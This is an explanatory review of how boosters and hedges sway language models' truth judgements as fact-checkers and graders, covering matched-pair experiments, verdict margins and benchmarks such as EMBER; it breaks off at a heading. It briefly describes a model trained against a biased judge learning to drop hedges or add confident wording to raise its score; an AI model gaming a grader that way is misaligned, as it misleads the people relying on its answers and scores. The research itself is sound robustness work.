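# Removing the influence of confident wording from language models' truth judgements

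## What truth judgements and confidence cues are

A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. People use these models to check facts, grade answers and produce feedback for training other models. Each of these jobs requires the model to judge whether a claim is true. That judgement can change with how confidently the claim is worded, even when the wording adds no evidence.

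Take the false claim that London is the capital of France. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, put falsehoods like this one to language models in many wordings. The plain version reads "The capital of France is London". One variant has "is definitely London", another "might be London". "Definitely" and "might" are confidence cues: they signal how sure the speaker is and add no evidence for the claim. A cue that signals certainty is a booster and a cue that signals doubt is a hedge. Strip both away and the core claim remains, the same in all three sentences. (Much of the literature speaks of epistemic markers, and of strengtheners and weakeners where this text has boosters and hedges.)

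A truth judgement is the model's verdict on a claim, which may be a word, a score or a choice between answers. If the verdict depended only on the core claim, the model would return "false" for all three sentences. If it returns "false" for the plain sentence and "true" for the boosted one, the word "definitely" caused the change, because nothing else differs between them. Showing this effect requires a matched pair, which is two inputs with the same core claim and different confidence cues. A single wrong verdict on a confident falsehood is weak evidence, because the model may lack the fact. The flip rate is the share of matched pairs on which the verdict changes.

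Hedges create a labelling problem that boosters mostly do not. Taken literally, "the capital of France might be London" is a statement about possibility, and it is not obvious whether to label it true or false. For this reason, *On Fact and Frequency* (2025), a study of false propositions reworded to express uncertainty, does not define a correct answer for the reworded sentences and reports only how often the verdict changed. An experimenter can avoid the ambiguity by asking about the core claim directly ("Is London the capital of France?"). Even then, a changed verdict need not be a mistake, since a speaker's confidence is sometimes a reason to believe them.

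### The three experimental settings

The simplest experiment gives the model a statement and asks for a label. A prompt in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) instructs the model to assess a statement's factual accuracy and return only "True" or "False". The model must rely on what it learned in training. Other experiments supply evidence. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) showed models a claim next to a table or figure from a scientific paper and asked whether the evidence supported or refuted it. In both kinds of experiment, two labels don't cover every case. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) adds "neither", for statements where the model's knowledge gives too little support to both the claim and its negation. A model limited to two labels must still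 choose one for these statements, and they are presumably where an added "definitely" is most likely to change the label.

In another setting, a language model acts as a judge, assessing claims or answers. The EMBER benchmark, from *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), tests judges in two ways. In the first, the judge is given a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and marks the candidate correct or incorrect. In the second, it is given a right and a wrong response to an instruction and picks one. Each response in the pair can be plain, boosted or hedged, which gives nine combinations. The experimenters ran every pair in both orders because judges tend to favour a response because of its position. In one item, which asks for the first prime number above 50, the right response opens with "I'm not sure" and gives 53, while the wrong one gives 51 "with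 a high degree of certainty".

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, used only that last, hardest combination. They took questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, had a model rewrite the wrong answers as certain and the right ones as doubtful, and counted how often the judge still picked the right one. It is a fair stress test. But with both answers changed at once, and no plain pair beside them, an error cannot be put down to the booster or to the hedge. (The paper's own sample of a hedged answer, on whether hair and nails grow after death, contains no hedge at all, so the rewriting may have been uneven.)

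In the third setting, a user asserts something and the model then answers a question about it. Du and colleagues put a false assertion before two yes/no questions, in our example whether Paris is the capital of France and whether London is. They counted the model as following the user only if it answered "no" then "yes", and as keeping to its memory only if it answered "yes" then "no". Asking both questions guards against a general tendency to answer "no". They also dropped every fact that the model got wrong without the assertion. Their measure, the context-following rate, is the share of cases in which the model followed the user, out of those in which it either followed the user or kept to its memory.

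This setting overlaps with research on sycophancy, the tendency of models to go along with a user's opinion. The two effects can be separated, at least in principle. A model may change its answer simply because the user holds a view, so isolating the effect of confidence requires comparing different wordings of the same view. *SWAY* (2026) measures this effect, namely how the model's agreement changes with the commitment conveyed by the user's wording.

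A test of truth judgements must also ask about the claim itself, rather than the user's belief in it. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, gave ten models prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is yes whether or not X is true, but when X was false, the models often answered no, apparently because they checked X instead of the user's belief. With four verbs of positive belief ("believe", "think", "suppose", "am certain"), accuracy on false claims averaged 48.3%, and an instruction not to fact-check raised it to 80.7%. An answer that changes with "I am certain that" may therefore reflect confusion about the question, and such results do not measure truth judgements.

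### Reading the verdict as a number

A model does not produce a word directly. Text enters and leaves it as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities: it raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total. To read a verdict, experimenters compare the logits ℓ of "true" and "false" at the point where the answer is due:

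$$m = \ell_{\text{true}} - \ell_{\text{false}}$$

A positive *m* means "true", a negative one "false". Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, call a gap of this kind the verdict margin, and average over several true-words and several false-words to compute it. If one ignores all other tokens, the probability of "true" follows from the margin alone, because the softmax total cancels:

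$$\frac{p_{\text{true}}}{p_{\text{true}} + p_{\text{false}}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}$$

The margin is the logarithm of the odds of "true" against "false". *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) records both the margin and the probability for each verdict, because probabilities close to 1 are hard to tell apart and their log-odds are easier to distinguish. Suppose a booster adds 1 to the margin. A claim that starts at −0.5 moves to +0.5, its probability rises from 0.38 to 0.62, and the verdict flips. A claim that starts at 3 moves to 4, its probability rises from 0.95 to 0.98, and the verdict stays the same. The booster shifts both margins equally, but a flip rate counts only the first change. Similarly, Wu and colleagues found that cautious rewording shifted the probability of "support" in nearly all models but mostly left accuracy unchanged. They estimated the probability by averaging ten sampled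 answers, a method that also works when a provider hides the logits.

The calculation involves small choices. "True" may begin with a capital or a space, and each variant is a different token, so *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) takes the highest logit among the variants of each word. A label may also span several tokens. Llama models split SUPPORTS into three, so De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, add up the log-probabilities of the pieces. The result may also vary between identical runs. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, the log-odds typically differed by 0.2 to 0.5 between repeated runs on a mixture-of-experts model (one that routes each token through only part of its network), compared with about 10⁻⁸ on ordinary dense models. I would not read much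 into a shift of 0.3 on a single claim when using that mixture-of-experts model.

### What lies between the wording and the verdict

The model turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer reads these vectors, computes something from them and adds the result back to them. The vector at a given layer and token is called an activation. The activation at the last layer determines the logits, so a confidence cue can change the verdict only by changing activations. Researchers can record activations and, in models whose weights are public, alter them while the model runs.

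A model's weights are the numbers that are set during training and stay the same from prompt to prompt. Fine-tuning changes them through further training on a narrower set of examples. De Lima and colleagues fine-tuned models on claims labelled SUPPORTS or REFUTES, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. They wanted to make the model easier to fool with one chosen style, which is the opposite of a correction, so they weakened the penalty for errors on false claims in that style.

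A reward model is a language model fine-tuned, usually on people's choices between pairs of answers, to give an answer a single score. Developers then train another model to produce answers that score well. The score serves as a judgement of the answer, so if confident wording raises it, the second model learns to write more confidently.

### The speaker's confidence and the model's own

A booster expresses the confidence of whoever worded the claim, which is different from the model's confidence in its own answer. A large literature on calibration deals with the model's confidence and how well it matches the model's accuracy. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) lists three ways to measure this confidence: the probability of the tokens in the answer, a score that the model reports when asked, and the probability of "True" when the prompt asks the model whether its own answer is correct.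 The third is easy to confuse with the verdict margin, which uses the same arithmetic but is a truth judgement about someone else's claim.

Measures of a model's own confidence agree poorly with one another. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 30 models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 and compared the ratings with the probability each model gave the option it chose. On individual questions, the correlation averaged 0.135. I therefore see no reason to expect that teaching a model to report its uncertainty honestly would also stop other people's confident wording from influencing its truth judgements.

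The way a model expresses confidence in its output becomes a confidence cue when another model judges that output. In human speakers, too, expressed confidence does not always reflect certainty. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes linguistics work on how people strengthen statements to persuade, and hedge to be polite or when speaking to someone of higher status.

### Cues that resemble confidence

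Experiments often mix confidence cues with other features of wording. The examples below come from Du and colleagues, except the majority opinion example, which follows a pattern in De Lima and colleagues.

| Kind of wording | Example | What it brings in |
|---|---|---|
| Booster | The capital of France is definitely London. | certainty |
| Hedge | The capital of France might be London. | doubt |
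| Cited authority | According to the World Factbook, the capital of France is London. | a source |
| Hearsay | I've heard that London is the capital of France. | an unnamed source, some doubt |
| Majority opinion | It is widely acknowledged that London is the capital of France. | other people's agreement |
| Emotional appeal | Just accept the goddamn truth that London is the capital of France! | pressure, some certainty |
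| Formal tone | The sovereign capital of the French Republic is London. | register |

Authority is the most important of these to keep separate, because a source, if real, is evidence. A cited source can also sway a judge that has better evidence. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge with access to the system it was grading confirmed that a database migration had moved all 200 rows, but still failed the run after seeing a false note attributed to an expert. Yin and colleagues test authority and confidence separately, and Claude Opus 4.6 picked the right answer in 99.0% of their confidence pairs but only 78.8% of their authority pairs. The separation is imperfect, because their instructions for boosted answers forbid citations but ask for the voice of an expert. In one of their authority examples, the right answer also ends with the hedge "not totally sure though",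 so some of the deference to authority they measure may be a penalty for expressing doubt.

First-person phrases are similarly ambiguous. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) uses "I believe the answer is" to attribute an answer to the user rather than to an expert or a reference work, but "I believe" is also a mild hedge.

Adding a confident phrase such as "It is an indisputable fact that" also makes an answer longer, and judges are known to favour long answers. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) instead swaps one marker for another ("might", "likely", "definitely") and checks that length does not change along with the tone. Emotional tone is harder to hold constant, since emphatic certainty tends to sound heated. *LLM Assertiveness can be Mechanistically Decomposed into Emotional and Logical Components* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that assertiveness has several components.

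Some words that look like confidence cues also change the core claim. For example, Wu and colleagues include rewrites that change "46.6% of participants" to "approximately 46.6%", which is true in more circumstances than the exact figure. A model that supports the looser claim more readily may only be responding to this difference in meaning. Word lists can help find such cases, but they can't determine by themselves whether a word changes the claim. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses lists of hedges, such as "perhaps" and "might", and boosters, such as "clearly" and "certainly". It ignores matches that closely follow a negation, so "not clearly" does not count as a booster.

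### Where the dependence does harm

A fact-checking system can miss a falsehood because of how it is worded. In *On Fact and Frequency*, about a quarter of the propositions that models had first classified as false lost that label when reworded to express uncertainty. Some of this is due to the ambiguity of hedged sentences, but a system that removes only what a model labels false would still let those sentences through.

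In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, language models grading answers marked down hedged ones more than confidently worded ones, while human judges graded on correctness. Developers use such automated grades to compare models, so a model that hedges can rank below a weaker one that does not.

Training on the grades makes the problem worse. Developers have been trying to get models to express uncertainty when they are uncertain, but a judge that penalises hedges discourages this. Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, cite work suggesting that training on human feedback can already reward confident rhetoric whether or not the content is accurate. A model trained against a judge with the same preference can easily raise its score by dropping "I'm not sure" and leaving the answer unchanged.

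## When a speaker's confidence should count as evidence

Correcting the influence of confident wording requires first deciding which part of that influence is a fault. A change in a model's verdict can be right, either because a hedge changes what the sentence means or because the speaker's confidence is a reason to believe them.

### What a hedged sentence means

"London is the capital of France" is true only if London is the capital of France. "London might be the capital of France" is true if the relevant body of knowledge leaves the possibility open, but the sentence does not specify whose knowledge is relevant. It is arguably true when said by a child who has never heard of Paris, and false when said by anyone with an atlas. "I think London is the capital of France", read literally, reports an opinion, so it is true if the speaker holds that opinion.

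| Wording, with *p* for the core claim | True, read literally, when | Can it be true if *p* is false? |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | *p* is the case | no |
| definitely *p* | *p* is the case, and beyond doubt | no |
| probably *p* | the available evidence favours *p* | yes |
| it might be that *p* | the available knowledge does not rule *p* out | yes |
| I think that *p* | the speaker thinks that *p* | yes |

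Adding a booster such as "definitely" to a false claim cannot make it true, so if the verdict then changes from "false" to "true", the new verdict is wrong about both the whole sentence and the core claim. If the added word is "might", the new verdict may be right about the whole sentence but still wrong about the core claim.

Some hedged statements may also contain no assertion to label true or false. Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, cite the view that a person who says "I suppose that" or "I guess that" asserts nothing, and so takes no responsibility for the truth of what follows. The rest of this section therefore assumes a direct question about whether the core claim is true.

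### Confidence as testimony

Even then, the wording can matter. People tend to sound surer of what they know, so the speaker's choice of "definitely" can be informative. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Write *w* for the wording:

$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid w)}{P(\text{false}\mid w)} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \times \frac{P(w\mid \text{true})}{P(w\mid \text{false})}$$

The left side is the posterior odds, the odds that the claim is true once the judge has seen the wording. The first factor on the right is the prior odds, based on everything else the judge knows. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely this speaker is to use this wording for a true claim as for a false one.

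If a speaker says "definitely" in 60% of their true claims and 30% of their false ones, the word has a likelihood ratio of 2. A judge who gave the claim a probability of 0.50 has prior odds of 1, which double to 2, so the probability should rise to about 0.67. A judge who started at 0.02 has prior odds of 1 to 49, which become 2 to 49, so the probability should rise only to about 0.04. If the speaker says "definitely" equally often in true and false claims, the ratio is 1 and neither judge should change their estimate.

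The same speaker's plain claims also carry information. The speaker leaves "definitely" out of 40% of true claims and 70% of false ones, a likelihood ratio of about 0.57, which lowers a judge's probability that a plain claim is true from 0.50 to 0.36. A judge who raises that probability when this speaker uses a booster must therefore lower it when the speaker doesn't.

In terms of the verdict margin, which is a log-odds, a likelihood ratio of 2 adds the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69, whatever the starting point. That shift flips a verdict only if the probability began between one third and one half. To lift a claim from 0.02 past 0.50, the speaker would have to say "definitely" more than 49 times as often when right as when wrong, and it is hard to imagine a speaker who does. So a flip on a fact that the model knows well is almost certainly a fault, whatever weight one gives to testimony.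 A flip on a claim about which the model was unsure might be reasonable. (This assumes that the margin is a fair measure of how probable the model takes the claim to be, which is itself open to doubt.)

*From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o follow rules of this kind, using several conditions from Bayesian epistemology. One condition requires that supporting evidence raise confidence, and another that irrelevant evidence not change it. The models answered questions with different kinds of evidence, and their accuracy and confidence were recorded. On science questions, correct evidence raised GPT-3.5's average stated confidence from 0.85 to 0.94, but evidence from an unrelated question lowered it to 0.71. The model also relied heavily on explanations that reached the right answer by a guess or a vague memory, which raised its accuracy from 67%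 to 85% but hardly changed its stated confidence.

These figures concern the model's confidence in its own answers. Because the model generated a new answer each time, the averages may also compare its confidence in different answers. Still, they suggest that we can't assume a model responds correctly to evidence, including the evidence in a speaker's tone.

### How people use a speaker's confidence

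People face the same problem and use a shortcut that Price and Stone (2004) named the confidence heuristic, which is to assume that more confident advice is better advice. This assumption is generally reasonable. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) notes that confidence and accuracy often go together in natural advice, although the link can be weak and some studies found none.

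The link between confidence and accuracy can also weaken over time. Wixted and Wells (2017) describe how a police officer could once assure a hesitant eyewitness that they had picked the right person. The witness then sounded certain in court despite having learned nothing new about the crime. Neuroscience News' *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications* summarises their conclusion that an eyewitness's confidence is informative only at the first identification, before such influences set in. The likelihood ratio of "I'm certain" therefore depends on what has happened to the speaker before they say it, as well as on who they are.

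Sah and colleagues separated confidence from accuracy by using invented advisers. Participants guessed people's weights from photographs of the head and shoulders, saw an adviser's estimate and could then revise their own. Some advisers claimed about 95% confidence and others about 30%. In the relevant trials, some advisers at each confidence level were always right and others were always wrong. The researchers measured an adviser's influence by how far participants moved toward the adviser's estimate, as a share of the initial gap between the two estimates.

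In the second study, with 377 participants, the effect of confidence depended on feedback. Participants who never learned whether the adviser was right moved 93% of the way towards confident advisers and 60% of the way towards unconfident ones. The adviser's accuracy made no difference to this group. Among participants who received free feedback after each photograph, accurate advisers had more influence than inaccurate ones, and confidence had no significant effect. A third group could buy feedback with lottery tickets. Confident advisers again had more influence, and participants with a confident adviser were less likely to buy any feedback (35%, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident adviser).

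A model that judges a single claim in a prompt is in much the same position as the participants without feedback, because it has no record of the speaker's past claims unless the prompt includes one. Unlike them, it often has good knowledge of its own about the claim.

Confidence can also count against a speaker who turns out to be wrong. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), Tenney and colleagues found that an error damaged witnesses' credibility more if they had been confident about it, and the less confident witness could then seem more credible. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney explain that, without other information, people assume a speaker's confidence is a valid guide to accuracy, but they drop this assumption once they see how well the two match. Judging speakers this way takes some sophistication, since according to *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*,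 adults discredited badly calibrated informants but children of five and six did not.

Pozzi and Mazzarella asked whether people care more about whether a confident claim turns out to be true or about whether the speaker had good grounds for confidence. Participants read statements from two witnesses to a car accident, who identified the same passenger, one confidently and one not. They then rated each witness's credibility from 1 to 6. In one experiment, both witnesses were wrong but had good grounds for their claim, because the passenger had an identical twin. In the other, both were right only by luck, since camera footage showed that they could not have seen his face.

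| What participants knew | Wrong for a good reason: confident / unconfident | Right by luck: confident / unconfident |
|---|---|---|
| The statements only | 4.38 / 3.79 | 4.42 / 4.03 |
| Also whether the witnesses were right | 2.67 / 4.10 | 4.79 / 4.10 |
| Also what evidence the witnesses had | 4.07 / 3.94 | 3.43 / 3.94 |

The confident witness who was wrong lost 1.7 points but regained most of them when people learned about the twin. Another confident witness was right but ended up with a lower rating than the unconfident one. People in these experiments treated confidence as a claim to have good evidence, and they gave speakers less credit when that evidence was missing, even if the statement was true. A language model can apply the same standard only if the text includes some information about the speaker's evidence, which the word "definitely" alone does not provide.

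### Features that correlate and features that carry meaning

Research on biased text classifiers offers a more exact way to separate the two legitimate roles of a hedge. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, argue that researchers use "spurious" for two kinds of feature. In a film review, the name Spielberg may correlate with positive labels, but replacing it doesn't change whether the review is positive. The word "not" also correlates with certain labels, but it is needed to label the text correctly, so the only mistake is to rely on it alone.

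They express the difference with two probabilities. Let *X* be a feature such as the presence of a word, *Y* the correct label, and *Y*(*X* = *x*) the label that the text would have if someone set the feature to *x*. For a given context:

$$\text{PN} = P\big(Y(X \neq x) \neq y \mid X = x,\ Y = y\big)$$

$$\text{PS} = P\big(Y(X = x) = y \mid X \neq x,\ Y \neq y\big)$$

The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that removing a feature changes the label. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that adding the feature produces the label. The word "Spielberg" scores low on both, while "not" has a high PN and a low PS.

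Joshi and colleagues do not classify hedges, but their definitions can be used to do so once the task is specified. If the task is to label the whole sentence, deleting "might" from "the capital of France might be London" can change the correct label, so PN is high. Adding "might" to a false claim does not always make it true ("two plus two might be five"), so PS is low. In this task "might" behaves like "not", and a model should use it. If the task is instead to judge the core claim, adding or deleting a hedge or booster never changes the correct label, because it does not alter which city is the capital of France. Both probabilities are then zero, which puts hedges and boosters in the same category as "Spielberg".

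The paper's causal model also applies to testimony. A feature can be correlated with a label because both have a common cause, and the paper calls this kind of dependence clearly spurious. For confident wording, the common cause is the speaker's knowledge, which makes the claim more likely to be true and the tone more likely to be sure. A Bayesian would object that such a correlation is still evidence, just as a falling barometer is evidence of rain without causing it.

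Both views are right, but about different situations. Joshi and colleagues call a model non-robust if it fails when someone intervenes on the feature, and intervening on wording breaks the link between how confident a statement sounds and what the speaker knows. A propagandist who adds "definitely" intervenes on wording, and so does an experimenter who writes a matched pair. A changed judgement on a matched pair therefore can't show how useful the same sensitivity to wording would be for judging ordinary, sincere speech.

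This distinction matters when removing features from a model. Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They then removed features from its activations by repeatedly finding and deleting the directions from which a linear classifier could read them. Removing an irrelevant feature, a pair of exclamation marks, had no significant effect on accuracy. Removing the overlap in words between the two sentences, which bears on whether one follows from the other, greatly reduced accuracy on the worst-affected group of examples. Hedges can be relevant too. For example, their test material includes the sentence "Probably the artists saw the authors", which does not entail that the artists saw the authors. A model stripped of all information about hedges would presumably get such cases wrong.

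### Two aims for a correction

The simplest aim is invariance: same core claim, same evidence, same verdict. If *m*(*c*, *e*, *w*) is the verdict margin for core claim *c*, evidence *e* and wording *w*, then for any two wordings

$$m(c, e, w) = m(c, e, w')$$

Veitch and colleagues, whose work Joshi and colleagues discuss, call the general form of this condition counterfactual invariance, and some training losses enforce it directly. The condition applies only when two statements offer the same evidence. "It's definitely Paris, I've just looked it up" tells the listener that the speaker checked, which "It's Paris" does not, so the condition allows a different verdict.

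The rival aim is to weight confidence by the speaker's reliability. The margin should then equal the one that the claim and evidence deserve on their own, *m*₀, plus the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for that speaker *s* and that wording:

$$m(c, e, w) = m_0(c, e) + \log \text{LR}_s(w)$$

Invariance is the special case in which the ratio is 1 for every wording. The weighted rule loses less information, but it requires an estimate of the ratio. A prompt often doesn't indicate who wrote the claim or how often they are right.

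Invariance is the better aim for a fact-checker, which handles claims from strangers. Some of them want to mislead, and they lose nothing by adding "definitely". The fact-checker also has its own knowledge or a set of documents to go on. When these don't settle a claim, it should judge the claim unsettled, even if the wording includes a booster.

The case for invariance is even stronger for a grader, because a model trained to score well can adapt its wording to the grader. Even if boosters went with correct answers at first, the trained model could learn to add them to wrong answers too. The ratio would then fall towards 1, and the grader would no longer have grounds for favouring boosters. A developer may still want to know whether an answer was suitably cautious, but that needs a separate score.

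When an assistant cannot check a claim, however, it should weight the speaker's confidence by reliability, even if it can only make a rough guess at the likelihood ratio. A user who writes "my flight definitely lands at six" should get different help with booking a taxi than one who writes "I think my flight lands at six", because users usually know more about their own flights than the assistant does and have no motive to exaggerate. The same rule does little harm when a user insists that London is the capital of France, because the prior odds are so low that a reasonable likelihood ratio does not change the verdict.

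### Reading hedges as probabilities

To weight a speaker's confidence properly, a model must know how much confidence the words convey. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*. They used statements that nobody could verify from the text, such as that a speaker's boss has two pets, so only the wording indicated how probable they were. Each sentence took the form "Maria believes it is likely that ...", with one of 14 expressions running from "almost certain" to "highly unlikely". The task was to rate from 0 to 100 how probable the statement was from the speaker's point of view.

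The researchers put the questions to 94 people and ten models. They scored each answer by the percentage of human responses that gave the same number for that expression. Always choosing the most popular number would score 27.6. Individual people averaged 17.6, while Gemini scored 25.4 and GPT-4 scored 24.4. Seven of the ten models agreed with the population significantly better than a typical person did. Two small models, OLMo (7B) and Gemma (2B), did not consistently give higher numbers to more confident expressions.

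Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, repeated the test on Llama 4 Maverick with 20 unverifiable statements. The model's numbers again rose with the confidence of the wording. The researchers wanted to use the model to judge how certain other models sounded, and a judge whose numbers didn't change with the wording would be useless for that. They describe their check as small.

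Belem and colleagues then switched to statements known to be true or false, such as ones about the capital of Peru. The question was still about the speaker's belief, so the facts should not have mattered. Agreement with the human reference fell by 4.3 points on average for the models and 0.9 for people. In the six best models, the average answer was 7.0 points lower for false statements than for true ones with the same expressions. In one of their examples, ChatGPT wrote headlines for two passages in which scientists called a finding "probable". When the finding was that human activity drives climate change, the headline said that the scientists "conclude" it. When the finding was a link between vaccines and autism, the headline said that the study "suggests" a "possible" link.

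Here the model's view of the facts alters its reading of the speaker's confidence, which is the reverse of the bias in truth judgements. Training a model to disregard boosters and hedges would not fix this, and the model might lose its good performance on the unverifiable statements. Those statements are therefore useful in tests for overcorrection, because a model that still understands hedges should give "almost certain" a much higher number than "unlikely" when it reads them.

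## How much confident wording changes verdicts

Adding a hedge to a claim usually makes a language model less likely to accept it. Adding a booster tends to have a smaller effect, and some judges mark an answer down for containing one. The effects vary widely in size. One judge changed almost half its verdicts when the answers it was grading contained hedges, and another changed about 3%. Part of that gap comes from the models and part from how experimenters built their matched pairs and what they counted.

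### Putting the cues in

Templates give the tightest control. Du and colleagues wrote ten sentence patterns for each kind of wording, and a program filled in the subject and the answer. This keeps the core claim fixed, but the sentences can sound stilted, and the method suits only short factual claims.

For longer answers, researchers have a language model add the cue. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, GPT-4o inserted phrases from a list of the 20 boosters and 20 hedges that language models produce most often. Common phrases appeared more often than rare ones, as they do in real output. People then checked the edited answers and fixed any that read awkwardly.

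Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, had Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite whole answers to be more or less assertive while changing as little else as possible. Because a rewrite can accidentally alter the content, they had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compare the answers in each rewritten pair, and they dropped the pair if the model no longer chose the answer that people had preferred. This filter also drops pairs in which the confident tone misled Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the remaining pairs are probably easier than average.

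When a model writes the cues, experimenters should check that the wording became more or less confident as intended. Ghafouri and colleagues built a scorer that could do this. Fourteen people rated the assertiveness of 800 texts, drawn equally from five sources that included newspaper comments, Reddit arguments and scientific writing. The correlation between a single rater and the average rating was around 0.7, so even people agree only fairly well on how confident a text sounds. The researchers compared several automatic scorers, from a classifier that counts epistemic words to a fine-tuned GPT-4o, and their method cut the mean squared error by more than half relative to earlier ones. Experimenters can use such scores to discard pairs whose tone barely differs. They could also relate the change in the verdict to the change in assertiveness, which is more informative than treating "might"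 and "I have no idea, but" as equally uncertain.

### What the measures count

Suppose a judge labels each claim true or false, once in plain wording and once with a cue. Let *a* be the share of pairs in which the cue changes the verdict from false to true, and *b* the share in which it changes the verdict from true to false. Then

$$\text{flip rate} = a + b \qquad\qquad \text{signed shift} = a - b$$

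The flip rate measures how often wording changes the verdict, and the signed shift measures the net direction of those changes. The flip rate can be much larger than the signed shift. In one part of the EMBER benchmark, the judge chooses between a right and a wrong answer. Adding hedges to both answers changed Llama-3-8B's choice in 22.1% of cases, but 12.0% went from wrong to right and 10.1% from right to wrong, so accuracy rose by only 1.9 points.

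Overall accuracy can hide even a strong shift of verdicts in one direction. When the same judge graded single answers, hedges lowered its accuracy on right answers from 95.0% to 47.8% and raised its accuracy on wrong answers from 46.8% to 87.2%, because it rejected far more answers of both kinds. On a test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, overall accuracy would have fallen only from 70.9% to 67.5%, and a reader would have concluded that hedges hardly matter. Experimenters should therefore report accuracy on right and wrong answers separately.

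If the model provides a verdict margin, the signed shift can be the average change in the margin:

$$\Delta m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[m_i(\text{with cue}) - m_i(\text{plain})\big]$$

Measuring changes in probability detects shifts too small to flip a verdict, which are common. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) studied judges that return a probability for each option instead of text in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*. Cues such as an emotional tone or a claimed majority moved the probability by more than 0.10 without flipping the verdict on 19 to 24% of prompts, about as often as they flipped it.

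Some verdicts would have changed without the cue, so Lukassen and colleagues sent every original prompt twice and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on repetition from the share that changed with the cue. They call the difference the excess. The correction matters even for recent models. On one of the two sets of questions, Claude Haiku 5.5 changed 9.3% of its verdicts when it received the same prompt again, and GPT-6.1 Sol changed 1.8%. A flip rate of 8% with the cue could therefore be a real effect for GPT-6.1 Sol but noise for Claude Haiku 5.5.

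### Early measurements and EMBER

In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) added 50 expressions to question-answering prompts, each of which conveyed certainty or doubt or cited a source. For example, a question might be followed by "I'm sure it's" or "I think it's", and the model supplied the rest. Accuracy varied by more than 80% with the choice of expression, and was 7% lower with expressions of high certainty than with expressions of low certainty. The researchers found that in a popular set of training texts, expressions of certainty tended to appear in questions and expressions of uncertainty in answers, so the models may have been imitating how people write on question-and-answer sites. The study showed that a few words of stated confidence can change what a model outputs, but it did not measure truth judgements, because the prompts gave the model no claim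 to assess.

EMBER, published the following year, does measure them. The part with reference answers has 2,000 answers to factual questions, half written by GPT-4 and half by the chatbot New Bing, each in a plain, a boosted and a hedged version. GPT-4 got 844 of its 1,000 answers right and 156 wrong. The table shows how many percentage points the share of GPT-4's answers that each judge marked correct changed from the plain version.

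| Judge | Booster, right answers | Booster, wrong answers | Hedge, right answers | Hedge, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | −4.9 | −14.8 | −47.2 | −40.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | −0.4 | −5.8 | −3.0 | −8.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −4.7 | −5.8 | −5.2 | −4.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.0 | +0.3 | +2.0 | +3.2 |
| GPT-4o | −1.5 | −1.2 | −19.0 | −6.5 |

Nearly every entry is negative, including those for boosters. The only exception is GPT-4 Turbo, which shifted slightly in the positive direction. The judge has the reference answer and can grade without using the answerer's confidence as evidence, so these shifts are not a sensible weighting of testimony.

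The penalty for some hedges could also be defended, because a strict grader might treat them as declining to answer. One hedged answer opens with "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" and then names an actor's character. Human graders apparently did not treat hedges this way. Nine people graded 100 answers, three people for each version, and were right 87.3% of the time on plain and boosted answers and 87.0% on hedged ones. The penalty also depends on whose answers are graded. On New Bing's right answers, it was 25.8 points with Llama-3-8B and 6.6 with GPT-4o, roughly half and a third of the penalties on GPT-4's right answers.

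In a further experiment, hedges reversed a comparison between two models. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o's plain answers beat GPT-3.5 Turbo's by 58.6% to 41.4%. When the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers alone, GPT-4o lost by 22.8% to 77.2%. Yet Llama-3-70B was one of the steadier judges in the table, with a shift of only 3 points on right answers. Hedges evidently affect verdicts much more when a judge must choose between two answers and has no reference to check them against.

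### False statements from a user

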